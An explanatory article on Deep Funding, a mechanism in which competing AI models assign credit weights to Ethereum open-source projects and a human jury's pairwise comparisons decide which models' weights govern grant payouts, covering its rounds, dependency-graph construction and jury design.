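# Deep Funding: AI models that set open-source grant weights under human jury review

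## What Deep Funding is and how its rounds have gone

Deep Funding is a method for dividing grant money among open-source software projects. Competitors submit AI or statistical models that assign each project a share of the credit. A human jury then answers a small sample of the same questions about credit, and the money is split according to the models that agree best with the jury. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the method in December 2024, and its organisers have since tried it on the software that Ethereum relies on. SingularityNET, a decentralised AI platform, runs an unrelated grant programme for AI developers that is also called Deep Funding.

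### The problem with existing grants

Ethereum depends on a few dozen well-known programs, which in turn depend on thousands of small software libraries. Most of these earn nothing from the people who use them. A funder who wants to support them all has to decide how much each deserves. According to Deep Funding's project description, most grant rounds need a committee or a group of donors with an opinion on every eligible project. Few people could form a considered opinion on fifty projects, let alone five thousand.

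Gitcoin, an organisation that runs grant rounds for open-source software, has mostly used quadratic funding. Members of the public donate to projects, and a central pool tops up the donations by a formula that favours many small donors over a few large ones. A hundred donations of $1 attract far more matching money than one donation of $100. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, written by the operators of Gitcoin's Deep Funding round, objects that this rewards projects for attracting many donors, or for faking them with extra accounts, and that donors lose nothing when they back a poor project.

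Their favourite example comes from Octant, another Ethereum grant programme. In its eighth funding period, Grow the Pie, an analytics dashboard, received the same amount as Protocol Guild, which represents the teams behind the core software that runs the network. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta concede that equal funding may be acceptable for a small one-off grant but argue that it cannot last once a programme pays out millions every year. *Gitcoin OSS Domain*, Gitcoin's proposal for the round, similarly reports that nine of twelve interviewees named infrastructure as the most underfunded area. One comparison and twelve interviews are too little evidence to measure how badly existing methods misallocate money, but they explain why the organisers wanted to replace popularity with expert judgment and needed a way to make the little expert judgment available go further.

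### Buterin's two ideas

The first idea, which Buterin proposed, is to ask how much of the credit for some outcome Y belongs to project X, rather than how much X contributed to humanity. The question about humanity has no natural scale and no obvious way to check an answer. A share of credit is a number between 0 and 1, and the shares for everything that contributed to Y must add up to 1. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) puts this change of question at the centre of the mechanism.

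A repository is the online folder that holds one software project's code, and in Deep Funding it is the unit that receives money. A dependency is software that another project needs in order to work. A dependency graph has an arrow from every project to each of its dependencies, and a weight is the share of credit on one of those arrows.

Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*, the project's website for the 2025 contest, divides the work into three levels:

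- At the top, the weights split the credit for Ethereum among a list of seed projects, the repositories that jurors compare directly for their value to Ethereum (the organisers call them seed nodes, or Level 1).
- Each seed project then gets an originality score, which is the share of its money that it keeps.
- A last set of weights splits the remainder among that project's dependencies.

Yeung and colleagues illustrate the originality score with two examples. The Brave web browser might score 0.2 because it builds on Google's Chromium. Solidity, the main language for writing programs on Ethereum, might score 0.8 because its developers try to use little outside code.

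A seed project with weight *w* and originality score *o* keeps *w* × *o* of the pot, and a dependency of that project with weight *d* receives *w* × (1 − *o*) × *d*. For example, if *w* is 0.05, *o* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.25, the seed project keeps $6,800 of a $170,000 pot and the dependency gets $425. A library that several seed projects depend on receives a share from each.

The same arithmetic can divide credit among contributors that aren't software. An example file from the project, reproduced by Yeung and colleagues, divides the credit for Ethereum's philosophical roots. In it, the cypherpunk movement keeps 0.4 of its share and passes on 0.6, and Swiss direct democracy receives a twentieth of the part passed on, or 0.03 of the movement's share. In practice, the organisers have built their graphs from code, and Gitcoin acknowledges that documentation, research, teaching and community work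 barely appear in a graph of which program uses which.

Buterin's second idea was to have an open market of AIs fill in the weights on the graph, which had more than 40,000 arrows in its first version. Anyone may enter an allocator model, meaning any AI or statistical method that produces a full list of weights. The person or team behind it is called a model builder. Builders may use whatever they like, including usage statistics, code analysis and their own knowledge of the field, because the organisers judge only the resulting weights.

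Human jurors check the models' weights by comparing pairs of projects. A juror answers a question such as "Has A or B been more valuable to Ethereum's success?" and usually adds a multiplier for how many times more valuable the chosen project is. The closer a model's weights come to the jury's comparisons, the better its score.

Buterin calls the general pattern distilled human judgment. It is meant for sets of questions too large for people to answer carefully. Competing models each answer every question, while a jury carefully answers a small random sample. A fixed rule then compares each model's answers with the jury's and either picks the closest model or blends several of the best. The jury therefore never reviews most of the weights that determine how grant money is divided. This makes sense only if model builders can't predict which questions the jury will answer, and if a model that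 agrees with the jurors on the sample also tends to agree with what they would have said about the rest.

### Why not put one AI in charge?

A simpler design is to write the community's wishes into the instructions of a single AI system and let it hand out the grants. Buterin discusses this design in his essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, published on 28 February 2025. He expects many groups to use it and thinks it will often work well enough, but he objects to using it for institutions that are meant to last. Those need what he calls credible neutrality, meaning that people who disagree with one another can all see that the mechanism was not built to favour anyone in particular. He had earlier proposed four tests for credible neutrality, and he holds that a large language model fails all of them.

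1. *The mechanism should not have particular people or outcomes written into it.* Training leaves a language model with a great many preferences about both, some of them surprising even to its developers.
2. *It should be open source, and outsiders should be able to verify that it runs as described.* A developer can publish a model's weights (in the other sense, the billions of numbers that make up the model) without anyone being able to read off from them how it will behave.
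3. *It should be simple.* A language model takes tens of billions of bits to specify.
4. *It should not change often.* The field moves so fast that an institution would want to replace its model every few months.

He proposes instead that a simple mechanism set the rules of a game in which AIs are the players. He compares this to a market economy, where property law is fairly crude and most of the intelligence comes from the people who trade under it. The players can be opaque, biased and short-lived, because the rules do not depend on any one of them. He also relies on the fact that an answer can be easier to check than to find. A sudoku, for example, is hard to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid.

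That comparison is somewhat generous to the jury, because two informed people can disagree about which of two repositories matters more, whereas a completed sudoku is either right or wrong. The argument against a single AI doesn't depend on the comparison, but Deep Funding itself passes the four tests only in part. The rule for comparing weights with jury answers is short and public. But the jury consists of particular people, and in Gitcoin's round a committee of three decides which of their answers count. The round's operators acknowledge that this committee "holds significant power". The design has also changed with nearly every round. Under the original plan, the winning model's weights would settle the whole payout, so a single AI would be in charge for that round. Deep Funding still has an advantage there, though a narrower one than the slogan suggests, because the winner is chosen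 in an open contest, under a rule that everyone could read beforehand, and has to win again next time.

### The rounds so far

*Deep Funding*, a visual guide on Gitcoin's forum, gave the first timetable, with models due by 20 February 2025 and results a week later.

On 25 December 2024, ChainCatcher's *Members of the Ethereum Foundation have launched a competition for predicting project* (2024) reported the start of a warm-up contest in which builders received 2,387 comparisons between projects to learn from and had to predict another 1,023. No jury took part, and predictions were scored against the amounts that projects had received from four earlier funding programmes between 2019 and 2024. Deep Funding counted 15 good entries. The contest gave builders practice, but a model could do well by reproducing the patterns of the grant methods that Deep Funding was supposed to improve on.

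The main contest opened on 10 February 2025 on Pond, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants had to submit 15,000 weights covering 34 seed projects and more than 5,000 dependencies. The organisers first set the deadline at 10 May, but a later thread for participants, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, gives 30 June. By the autumn they had reduced the task to the top level only, with 45 repositories to weigh by 6 October. They had also opened a prediction market alongside the contest.

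This smaller exercise is the trial run, which the operators describe as the first implementation of Buterin's idea. Thirty entries competed. The jurors made about 700 comparisons, a lot for 45 repositories, which form only 990 possible pairs. The trial run could therefore show whether models can match a jury, but it could show much less about whether a few human answers can govern a very large number of weights, which is the problem the method was invented to solve.

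The next round, GG24, is part of the grant programme Gitcoin Grants 24. It covers 98 seed projects and their dependencies, roughly 3,000 repositories in all. The operators had about 500 jury answers across all three levels when they wrote their update. Prices in a prediction market, rather than a winning model, set the weights in this round.

| Dates | Round | What the models weigh | Money | Source |
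|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | First plan | Over 40,000 links between projects | $250,000: $170,000 for projects, $40,000 for the best model, $40,000 for open-source models | Gitcoin |
| From 25 December 2024 | Mini-contest | 1,023 comparisons of past funding | $20,000 in prizes | ChainCatcher |
| From February 2025 | Contest on Pond | 34 seed projects, over 5,000 dependencies | $220,000: $170,000 for projects, $50,000 in prizes | Deep Funding |
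| To October 2025 | Trial run | 45 repositories | $25,000 for the contest; payout to projects not stated | *Gitcoin OSS Domain* |
| From October 2025 | GG24 round | 98 seed projects and their dependencies | $350,000 for projects, $80,000 planned for running costs | *Gitcoin OSS Domain* |

The prize totals seem contradictory because they come from different dates. Between the first plan and the contest on Pond, the $170,000 for projects stayed the same, while the prize money fell from $80,000 to $50,000. Of that $50,000, $30,000 was for builders and $20,000 was for people who improved the design of the competition. The mini-contest's $20,000 may explain part of the drop, although the organisers never say so. Gitcoin's *DeepFunding*, a page about the platform, lists $25,000 alongside the original $250,000. The smaller figure fits the budget of the later, smaller contests on Pond, so the page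 probably combines figures from two periods.

Two statements in the operators' own update also conflict. They call GG24 "the first time it is used to distribute money", but a few paragraphs later they report that the trial run's winning model divided funds among the 45 repositories through Drips, a service for splitting payments between software projects. "First" most likely refers to the market version, since the sentence introduces a table comparing Deep Funding with quadratic funding, and in that table the weights come from market prices. If so, one model's weights had already been used to distribute money before GG24 began. The operators do not say how much, or whether it was the $170,000 from the first plan.

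Buterin committed half of the $350,000 for GG24, and Gitcoin's matching pool was to provide the rest. The planned running costs are $80,000, or about 23 cents for every dollar set aside for projects. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network's development, covered $55,000 of this. *Gitcoin OSS Domain* earmarks $30,000 of the foundation's share as liquidity, the money that lets people trade in the prediction market. Most of that may come back, since the operators recovered about $38,000 of the roughly $44,000 they put in during the trial run.

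The original plan was to divide the money when GG24 ended. Its donation window closed on 28 October 2025, but the operators later moved the end of the round to the close of the next programme, GG25. Jurors were the bottleneck. Allan Niemerg, who built the new jury app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that after about three months of collection, roughly 20 jurors had finished all the questions, and that the work was still going on. One contest entry is dated May 2026, and a builder noted in write-ups on Gitcoin's forum, online by July, that new jury data kept arriving. In October 2026 the *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* thread still opened by describing the contests and the market as ongoing, though that wording dates from the launch and is weak evidence by itself. No public report of a payout has turned up.

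Buterin's view has become more qualified. He commented after Gitcoin published its review of a related challenge, in which eleven models forecast how the previous programme, GG23, would split $1.5 million. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*, he praised Deep Funding for rewarding merit and for using AI in a way that preserves human agency. But he also said that it had a "stable era" feel, because it assumes that a large community will agree to put its money into one mechanism. GG24 has not tested that assumption much, because half of its pool came from Buterin.

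## Choosing the projects and mapping their dependencies

Before any model can propose a weight, the organisers must decide which projects to list and which software each one uses. Jurors and models assess only these projects and dependencies, so a project left out gets no funding, even if jurors would have rated it highly.

### The graph and its formulas

Yeung and colleagues assign each of the three levels its own kind of weight, a number between 0 and 1. The weights from Ethereum to its seed projects sum to 1, and so do the weights from each seed project to its dependencies. The originality scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, because each one concerns a single project.

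A dependency's weight is specific to one seed project. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* notes that the library dynamic-ssz has 59% of the dependency credit for the tool checkpointz but is irrelevant to Hardhat, a toolkit for Ethereum developers.

To find a dependency's total share, one multiplies the numbers along each path that leads to it from Ethereum, and then adds the paths together. Buterin's example has two paths to the same contributor:

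0.205 × 0.6 × 0.173 + 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201 ≈ 0.021 + 0.025 ≈ 0.047

On the first path, an intermediary has 20.5% of the credit and passes on 60% of it. The contributor gets 17.3% of the amount passed on, or about 2.1% of all the credit. The other path adds about 2.5%, for a total of roughly 4.7%. A library that many projects use a little can therefore earn more than one that a single project uses heavily.

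The operators of the GG24 round give the example of go-ethereum, one of the main programs for running an Ethereum node. If its weight is 0.1, its share of the $350,000 is $35,000. With an originality score of 0.8, it keeps $28,000, and its dependencies share the other $7,000.

A weight of 0.1 is high. When the operators wrote, the market priced go-ethereum at 3.1%. With an originality score of 0.8, it would keep $8,680 and its dependencies would share $2,170. If all 98 seed projects had that score, their dependencies would share $70,000, an average of about $24 for each of some 2,900 repositories. Since a few libraries receive most of the credit within each project, many others would get less than the cost of claiming the money.

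Yeung and colleagues describe a general version of the formulas in which the shares for a project's own work, its known dependencies and an "unknown" remainder sum to 1. GG24 uses a version without this remainder, so the listed dependencies divide everything the seed project passes on. If an important library is missing from the list, its share goes to the dependencies that are listed.

### How the graph shrank and grew

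Gitcoin describes a first graph with more than 40,000 links, which started from eleven client programs (the software that runs the Ethereum network) and extended two steps out from them. The version for the 2025 contest was much smaller. Deep Funding's *Dependency Graph*, the project's public store of data and code, counts 5,024 dependencies and 14,927 links, which are the source of the contest's "15,000 weights". (Its summary gives 31 seed projects, but the list below the summary names 34, the same number as in the contest.) The drop may be partly because the later graph starts from Ethereum itself and stops two steps out, which is only one step beyond the client programs.

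The organisers built this version by starting with the main client programs and adding development tools and other infrastructure. They read each repository's software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the packages a program contains, and then tried to match every package to a public repository. Open Source Observer's *Map Dependencies* includes a query that does this matching.

The method covers some kinds of software far better than others. Of nearly 7,500 packages, 5,575 were in JavaScript, whose developers tend to publish code in very small packages. The organisers looked for packages in only three other languages (Go, Rust and Python), so they would have missed the Java libraries that Besu and Teku, two of the client programs on their list, depend on.

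The trial run left out dependencies and covered 45 repositories. According to Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, the page that lists the resulting split, the organisers took 44 of them from three existing groups: Protocol Guild, the Dev Tooling Guild and Argot Collective, which maintains the Solidity language. The 45th was Drips' own front end. GG24 then expanded to 98 seed projects and included dependencies again.

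### How GG24 arrived at 98 projects

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* sets out the procedure:

1. The operators carried over 44 repositories from the trial run without any checks. These were presumably the 44 from the three groups, without the Drips front end.
2. They gathered 201 new candidates through an open call, in which projects from Gitcoin's parallel quadratic funding round could take part. They also asked experts which repositories mattered and added those by hand.
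3. The winning model from the trial run picked the top 80 of the 201.
4. The operators removed repositories with no code change in the previous three months, and those that described themselves as apps rather than infrastructure. This left 53.
5. They added Deep Funding's own repository, so that the mechanism could help to pay for itself.

That makes 44 + 53 + 1 = 98. The winning model then supplied the opening prices for the prediction market.

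The model rejected 121 candidates, but 45 of the 98 projects never had to pass it, and people removed about a third of those it picked. The operators call the selection "primarily algorithmic" and say that no funding mechanism had chosen its participants this way before. They applied their rules after the ranking and did not refill the 27 empty places, so a repository ranked 81st could miss the round even if it met every rule. Checking the rules first would have avoided this with no drawback.

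A larger concern is that the jury had no part in the selection. Jurors had compared the 45 repositories in the trial run, and the organisers assumed that a model that did well on those would also rank 201 new ones sensibly. No juror has compared the rejected candidates since, so the jury's data can't show whether any were wrongly rejected. Drips links the winning weights to a file by David Gasquez, so one builder's model determined which new candidates could compete and their starting prices. A funder who wanted to keep harmful projects out would also have to act at this stage, because later stages only divide money among projects already on the list.

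The operators alone decided to include Deep Funding's own repository. One contest entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* deliberately gave it a lower weight, counting it among several projects that Ethereum could do without. Jurors and traders can still give it a very low weight, which limits what the operators gain by adding it.

### Cleaning up the dependency lists

According to Yeung and colleagues, some maintainers (the people who look after a repository) complained that the early graph was missing their core dependencies, while others complained that it included too many irrelevant ones.

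Most of the irrelevant entries were transitive dependencies, meaning libraries that a project's own libraries use. *Lessons from Building Verdict* gives the example of a project with 20 direct dependencies and 200 in its lockfile, the file that records every package the project installs. The lists also included build tools and test libraries. As a result, maintainers in the first phase of data collection had to say how many times more valuable a critical consensus library was than a code formatter, and the exercise largely failed.

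For GG24, Niemerg started from 13,099 pairs of a seed project and a dependency, about 134 for each seed project. He used an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and could search text and read files. For each pair, the agent searched the project's code for signs that the dependency was indirect, such as an "indirect" note in a Go project's settings or a library that appeared only in the lockfile. It stopped at the first sign to keep costs down. With up to 100 copies running at once, the job took hours and cost $10 to $15, about a tenth of a cent per pair.

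Niemerg reports that the agent classed about 79% of the pairs as unused or transitive, and that 5,314 remained. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because removing 79% of 13,099 pairs would leave about 2,750, while 5,314 remaining means that the agent removed about 59%. The files that contest entrants used don't resolve the discrepancy. One has 3,517 pairs for all 98 seed projects, and the contest used 3,677 pairs for 83 of them, with between 5 and 70 dependencies each. Further trimming may explain why these files have fewer than 5,314 pairs, but the organisers don't describe any. The contest's 3,677 is the safest figure for the number of dependency weights the models had to supply.

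The agent then read the code again for each surviving pair and reported how widely the project used the dependency and for what. A language model compared random pairs of dependencies, about five comparisons for every dependency on a project's list. It had to argue the best case for each side before choosing. Niemerg told it to consider:

- how much of the project's functionality the dependency makes possible
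- what would break without it
- how hard it would be to replace
- how much work it had saved the project's developers
- how much of the relevant job it does, compared with the project's own code

A fitting procedure turned these comparisons into a starting weight for each dependency.

The cleaned lists are much easier for a maintainer to review, but Niemerg gives no error rate for the filter. A library that the filter wrongly discards gets nothing from that project. Labels such as "test library" can also mislead. One entrant found that language models rated the library chai between 1 and 4 out of 10 for Hardhat because they assumed it was only a testing aid, although 161 of Hardhat's files import it.

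Removing transitive dependencies also excludes any library that Ethereum's clients use only through another library, unless some other seed project uses it directly. Better filtering wouldn't fix this, because GG24's graph ends at direct dependencies. In a graph with many levels, the excluded library would receive its share through the library that uses it, by the same multiplication along paths. Deep Funding promises in its own description to reach the maintainer of "an obscure but critical library", yet such libraries are often several steps down.

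### Repositories, the cap and entry bonds

The operators chose the repository as the unit because they wanted jurors to look at code rather than at an organisation's brand. This unit also fits the dependency data, which links packages to repositories. But how a team arranges its code has little to do with the value of its work. Grow the Pie keeps its code in three repositories, and none of them qualified alone. A ranking with a cut-off penalises a team for splitting its work across repositories, though after admission the team may gain from splitting it. The operators suggest letting related repositories enter as a cluster. Gasquez, in his notes on Deep Funding, would let applicants enter as a repository, a framework or a whole organisation, and leave jurors to resolve conflicts by comparing them. That would help Grow the Pie, but someone would still have to stop an organisation and its own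 repositories from collecting credit for the same work.

Yeung and colleagues propose that at most 128 projects should receive money under any one parent, with the weight of the others redistributed among those that do. They and the GG24 operators justify the number by Zipf's law, under which the second-largest item is half the size of the largest, the third is a third, and the 128th is 1/128. But the same law would make the last of 500 projects worth 1/500 of the first, so it isn't a reason to choose 128 in particular. The cap is a judgment about how small a grant is worth making. With 128 projects and $350,000, the law would give the top project about $64,000 and the last about $500. Doubling the list to 256 would move about 11% of the money to the added projects.

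GG24's early prices were also much flatter than Zipf's law predicts. The leading project stood at 3.3%, compared with the roughly 19% the law predicts for a round of 98 projects. The second stood at 3.1%, so the top 10 could have had at most about 31% in total, although the operators write that the top 10 receive more than the bottom 90. When prices are this flat, a cut-off excludes projects worth nearly as much as some it admits.

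The operators want to replace their own screening of new entries with bonds. Anyone could propose a project by putting up money, and would lose some or all of it if the project failed to make the top 128. Yeung and colleagues suggest that forfeited bonds could help pay jurors. A plan for GG25 would use bonds to fill the 28 to 30 places still free, with the required bond rising with each nomination, without limit.

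Bonds would deter frivolous entries without the need for a committee. They would also favour people with money to lock up and, if the price rises over time, people who nominate early. For a project that can expect $500, even a modest bond may not be worth the risk. Gasquez suggests outsiders could stake money on a proposed link and earn a reward if it receives funding, while others could stake against it. A maintainer with no spare cash could then rely on a backer. GG24 used no entry bonds, so there is no evidence yet of who would post them.

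### Keeping the graph current

A dependency graph starts to go out of date as soon as someone publishes it. The organisers dropped web3.js, once a seed project, after its developers announced that they were retiring it. Gasquez points out that a major new release can change a project's proper weight within weeks. Yeung and colleagues hoped that frequent, automatic rounds would keep the values current, but GG24 entrants were still weighing the same 98 projects in May 2026, months after the operators had checked for recent code changes. A project that was active then may have been idle since.

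*Collaborative Dependency Graphs* (Gasquez, 2026) argues that better ways of dividing money won't help if the dependency graph is poor. Gasquez says that a single organisation usually publishes the graph, that it covers little besides code, and that nobody can tell which links are well supported, disputed or missing. He proposes storing each link as a signed and dated claim, which others could support or dispute without overwriting it. Maintainers would declare their important dependencies, bots would suggest more, and reviewers would check them. A claim could also record that a program follows a technical standard or draws on a research paper. Each funder would then decide whose claims to trust and build its own graph from them.

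This would make errors easier to find and correct, and it would let the map include unpaid influences such as research. Gasquez acknowledges that it would also attract false claims once money depended on them, so he wants every claim to be easy to contest. Funders would still have to choose whom to trust, and that choice could shift as much money as the weights do. Gasquez sees the problem as more about governance than technology.

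## Collecting judgments from the jury

The organisers use a few hundred jury answers to score models and settle the prediction market. The rest of a round therefore depends on who answers, what they are asked and how the app presents the questions.

### What jurors answer

Jurors compare seed projects in pairs and give a multiplier for each pair. With percentages, the shares of all 98 projects would have to add up to 100%, so a juror who gave go-ethereum 10% would also be making a claim about the other 97. Gasquez (2025) points out in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* that it is easier to say "I prefer A over B" than to say that A should get 30% and B 20%, especially with thousands of items. Comparisons also remain usable when the organisers add a project, whereas percentages would need revising.

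In GG24, however, jurors compare pairs only at the top level. They estimate originality scores directly, and maintainers edit a table of weights for dependencies. Percentages are less of a problem in these two tasks, because an originality score concerns one project at a time and maintainers know their own dependencies well. Popularity statistics would be a poor substitute for the jurors' originality scores. *Field Notebook*, an analysis on Gitcoin's forum, found almost no correlation between the scores and a repository's stars, size or age (0.12 at most, where 1 would be a perfect match).

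### Experts or anyone?

For the 2025 contest, people could join the jury only by nomination, invitation or application. According to Deep Funding, the trial run's 45 jurors included Buterin, Mark Tyneway of Optimism (a network built on Ethereum), Toni Wahrstatter and Alex Stokes of the Ethereum Foundation, and developers of the main client programs. GG24 opened the jury to anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for an Ethereum account. This meant jurors didn't have to sign up formally, and it gave the organisers some information for filtering out spam.

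*The Pairwise Paradigm* (2025), an essay by a longtime advocate of comparison voting who helped develop the ideas behind the trial's voting tool, argues that comparisons work best with a large and varied group who know something about the field. Experts who have already made up their minds may prefer to enter weights directly. During the pilot, a senior member of the Ethereum community complained that comparisons made it harder to express his or her clear opinions about the right weights. This complaint probably applies to only a few people, since GG24 jurors said they didn't know all 98 projects. Still, Deep Funding has mostly asked a small group of experts, for whom comparisons are less effective according to the essay.

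Yeung and colleagues want the jury to mix specialists and generalists, and want to prioritise scores that both groups agree on. They also suggest hiding jurors' identities while the prediction market is open, so that traders can't profit from knowing a particular juror's biases. In his notes on Deep Funding, Gasquez wants jurors to be public so that they can build reputations. He recognises that if jurors earn reputation by coming close to the final result, they will drift towards the average opinion. The organisers could satisfy both sides by naming the jurors once trading ends.

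### Which pairs to show

The original app showed each juror two repositories at random. Random pairs include obscure projects as often as famous ones, and a juror with a favourite will mostly see pairs that don't include it. The drawback is that 98 projects make 4,753 possible pairs. *The Pairwise Paradigm* estimates that calculating weights for even 50 items directly from comparisons might take 2,000 votes. Deep Funding can use fewer because jurors only help choose among weights that models have already proposed.

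Star grouping is one of two ways the essay describes to use jurors' time more efficiently. Jurors first give every project one to five stars, then compare only projects with the same number of stars. If the five groups are equal in size, this removes about 80% of the pairs. But it also removes every comparison between a five-star project and a one-star project, so the answers can't show how much more the five-star project deserves.

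Active ranking concentrates on pairs whose outcome is still uncertain. If *a* jurors have chosen one project and *b* the other, the software measures the uncertainty as

*ab* / ((*a* + *b*)² × (*a* + *b* + 1))

This is the variance of a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. A pair with a 2–2 vote scores 0.05, one with a 10–10 vote about 0.012, and one with a 19–1 vote about 0.002. The software shows high-scoring pairs more often. Early voters could therefore influence which pairs later voters see, and a manipulator could exploit this. Another drawback for Deep Funding would be that the jury would test models mainly on close calls.

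In Verdict, the jury app that Niemerg built for GG24, a juror first picks the three most valuable repositories from the full list, then receives seven random ones and can swap any of them for another random one. *Lessons from Building Verdict* explains that the projects due to receive the most money needed the most data, and that picking a top three amounts to many comparisons. In a list of 98, choosing three implies that each of them beats the other 95, which makes 285 comparisons.

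Those implied comparisons are worth little if the juror doesn't know most of the list, and several jurors said the selection screen made them anxious for this reason. The app also sorted the list by estimated value, so projects near the top got extra attention. Niemerg intended this, but it means that a project's existing rank can influence whether jurors examine it at all, and that model builders can more easily predict which projects the jury will examine.

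Two other formats failed in testing. Jurors disliked naming the least valuable repository because they would have had to read the whole list to do it properly. Niemerg also tried asking jurors to name a project similar in value to a given one, hoping to collect close comparisons, which are the most informative, but jurors found this harder than judging a random pair.

### What the first 611 judgments showed

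Between 24 December 2024 and 31 March 2025, 51 jurors gave 611 judgments. According to an August 2025 analysis, 30 jurors made 402 comparisons among 35 seed projects, and 21 jurors made 209 comparisons among 144 dependencies.

The analysis measured agreement on pairs that exactly two jurors had judged, ignoring the multipliers. The two jurors chose the same winner in 63% of the 60 seed-project pairs and 89% of the 28 dependency pairs. Random choices would agree half the time on average. With so few pairs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 74% for seed projects and from 73% to 96% for dependencies.

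*The Pairwise Paradigm* overstates this agreement for the seed projects, whose weights matter most to the payout, by calling it "remarkably consistent". If every pair were equally hard to judge, 63% agreement would mean that each juror picked the majority's favourite only about three times in four.

The 89% is also less impressive than it looks. Jurors easily agree when one dependency is vital and the other is a minor utility, and the early dependency lists were full of such pairs before Niemerg cleaned them.

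The organisers also argued about how long jurors should think, with suggestions ranging from five seconds to ten minutes per pair. The median time was 2.8 minutes for seed projects and 1.3 minutes for dependencies. For seed projects, the analysis found no correlation between a juror's thinking time and the multiplier. When two jurors judged the same pair, the slower one rarely gave a very different answer, and the differences looked random. For dependencies, the slower juror usually gave a smaller multiplier but rarely chose a different winner.

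These results don't show that thinking is useless, because the analysis estimated the times from the gaps between votes, which include typing and interruptions, and jurors probably spend longer on harder pairs. *The Pairwise Paradigm* nevertheless recommends about 30 seconds per pair, so that a juror could make ten comparisons in five minutes. The median time in the seed-project data was 2.8 minutes, so the data provide little evidence about answers given that quickly. The GG24 operators instead expected jurors to take between 2 and 20 minutes per question.

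### Sorting out the counts

Several similar totals for the jury data are in circulation, and they cover different sets of answers.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 611 | Judgments on seed projects (402) and dependencies (209) up to 31 March 2025 |
| About 650 | Comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months of the trial run |
| 700 | The GG24 operators' figure for the trial run |
| 628 | Rows in the public file of trial-run comparisons |
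| 407 | Comparisons released for training models or scoring them on the public leaderboard |
| 374 | Comparisons that one model builder could use, after dropping those involving repositories outside the final 45 |

The 407 are part of the 628. The organisers said in a reply under *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that they kept the other 221 private to determine the final ranking. They also said they had more answers in reserve, which may account for the gap between 628 and 700. The 374 comes from an entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. Another entry in that thread uses 612 comparisons that look like the early jury data but came from nine language models.

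When the operators wrote their update, they had separate data for GG24: about 200 comparisons of seed projects, 50 judgments on originality and 240 on dependencies.

### Should jurors say how much better?

Niemerg examined the trial data before building Verdict and found that jurors gave a median multiplier of 5. He then found the set of project values that best fit all the comparisons, and the median ratio between two projects in that set was only 1.8. He concluded that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three, partly because they did not know what a reasonable multiplier was. Jurors also disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher, close to the 37% implied by the earlier analysis.

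The disagreement could account for much of the gap between 5 and 1.8. Suppose that for every pair, 72% of jurors prefer one project, 28% prefer the other, and everyone gives a multiplier of 5. Two jurors picked at random would then disagree about 40% of the time. Opposing answers would partly cancel out, leaving an average ratio of about 2 (taken on a logarithmic scale, so that "5 times more" and "5 times less" balance). Some jurors may have exaggerated, but a low consensus ratio can also arise when jurors hold strong and opposite opinions.

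One juror rated Solidity 999 times more valuable than Remix, a tool for writing and testing Ethereum programs. Once reconciled with the other data, this comparison gave Solidity roughly 25% of all the funding. The juror may not have wanted that, and the app did not show jurors the consequences of their answers. The scoring rule determines how much one extreme answer can distort the result.

*The Pairwise Paradigm* argues that jurors should normally just choose a winner. It says that among untrained people, the strength of a stated preference often reflects mood or personality more than the projects themselves. Gasquez also prefers a simple choice and adds that the multiplier depends on the order in which jurors see the pairs. A juror who has just used 10 for a modest difference may feel obliged to use 100 for a large one, while another never goes above 5.

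The operators of the GG24 round kept the multiplier because they feared that simple choices would lead to "peanut butter" spreads, in which every project gets a similar amount. They also worried that flat spreads would reward teams for splitting their code into several repositories, since each part would earn nearly as much as the whole.

Simple choices between projects can produce very unequal weights. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn choices into weights, the probability that a juror prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If three-quarters of jurors prefer A, its weight is three times B's. If all of them do, the choices set no upper limit on the ratio. The model's main weakness is that it bases the size of a difference on how often jurors agree about it. A project that everyone considers slightly better can therefore end up with a far larger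 weight than its rival.

In the forum discussion of *The Pairwise Paradigm*, a commenter raised a more basic objection, that people do care about some things much more than others, even if they struggle to quantify the difference. On this view, a simple choice is a convenient approximation that discards real information. The essay's author agreed that intensity matters but doubted that anyone could measure it well. Noisy multipliers have to be cleaned up, and whoever cleans them gains power over the result, which the author saw happening in Deep Funding.

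Research from other fields gives some support to both sides. *The Pairwise Paradigm* cites a study of language models in which distractions such as excessive enthusiasm made an answer more likely to win a direct comparison but had little effect on its numerical rating. It also cites research in which people's ratings of their own well-being predicted later decisions, such as moving house. Numerical ratings can therefore be informative, but neither study involved people rating software they barely knew.

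Gasquez proposes a compromise in which jurors and models produce only the ranking, and a fixed curve such as Zipf's law sets the grant amounts. This would remove the multiplier without flattening the payout, but the organisers would then decide how unequal the grants should be. The choice between the two formats remains untested for Deep Funding, though the GG24 operators say a jury that only picks winners would be worth trying.

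### Verdict and its AI aids

Niemerg built the Verdict app between October and December 2025 to give jurors more help than two names and a box for the multiplier. Jurors can skip a pair and return to it later, and they must explain their choices in writing. The app also has three AI features, each of which saves work but may influence the user's choices.

Each of the 98 seed projects has a one-paragraph summary of what it does, its role in Ethereum and roughly how widely people use it. Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature, and some who might have skipped an unfamiliar pair answered it after reading them.

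Niemerg's first descriptions read like advertising, because language models tend to describe every project as important. To fix this, he told the model each project's position in Gasquez's ranking (the "Elo weights", named after the chess rating system) and gave it four examples of suitable wording for projects at different levels. The results are more factual, but their tone reflects Gasquez's ranking, when jurors were supposed to judge for themselves how the projects rank. *The Pairwise Paradigm* notes that Verdict dropped the usage figures shown in the trial app, so jurors have less to check the text against.

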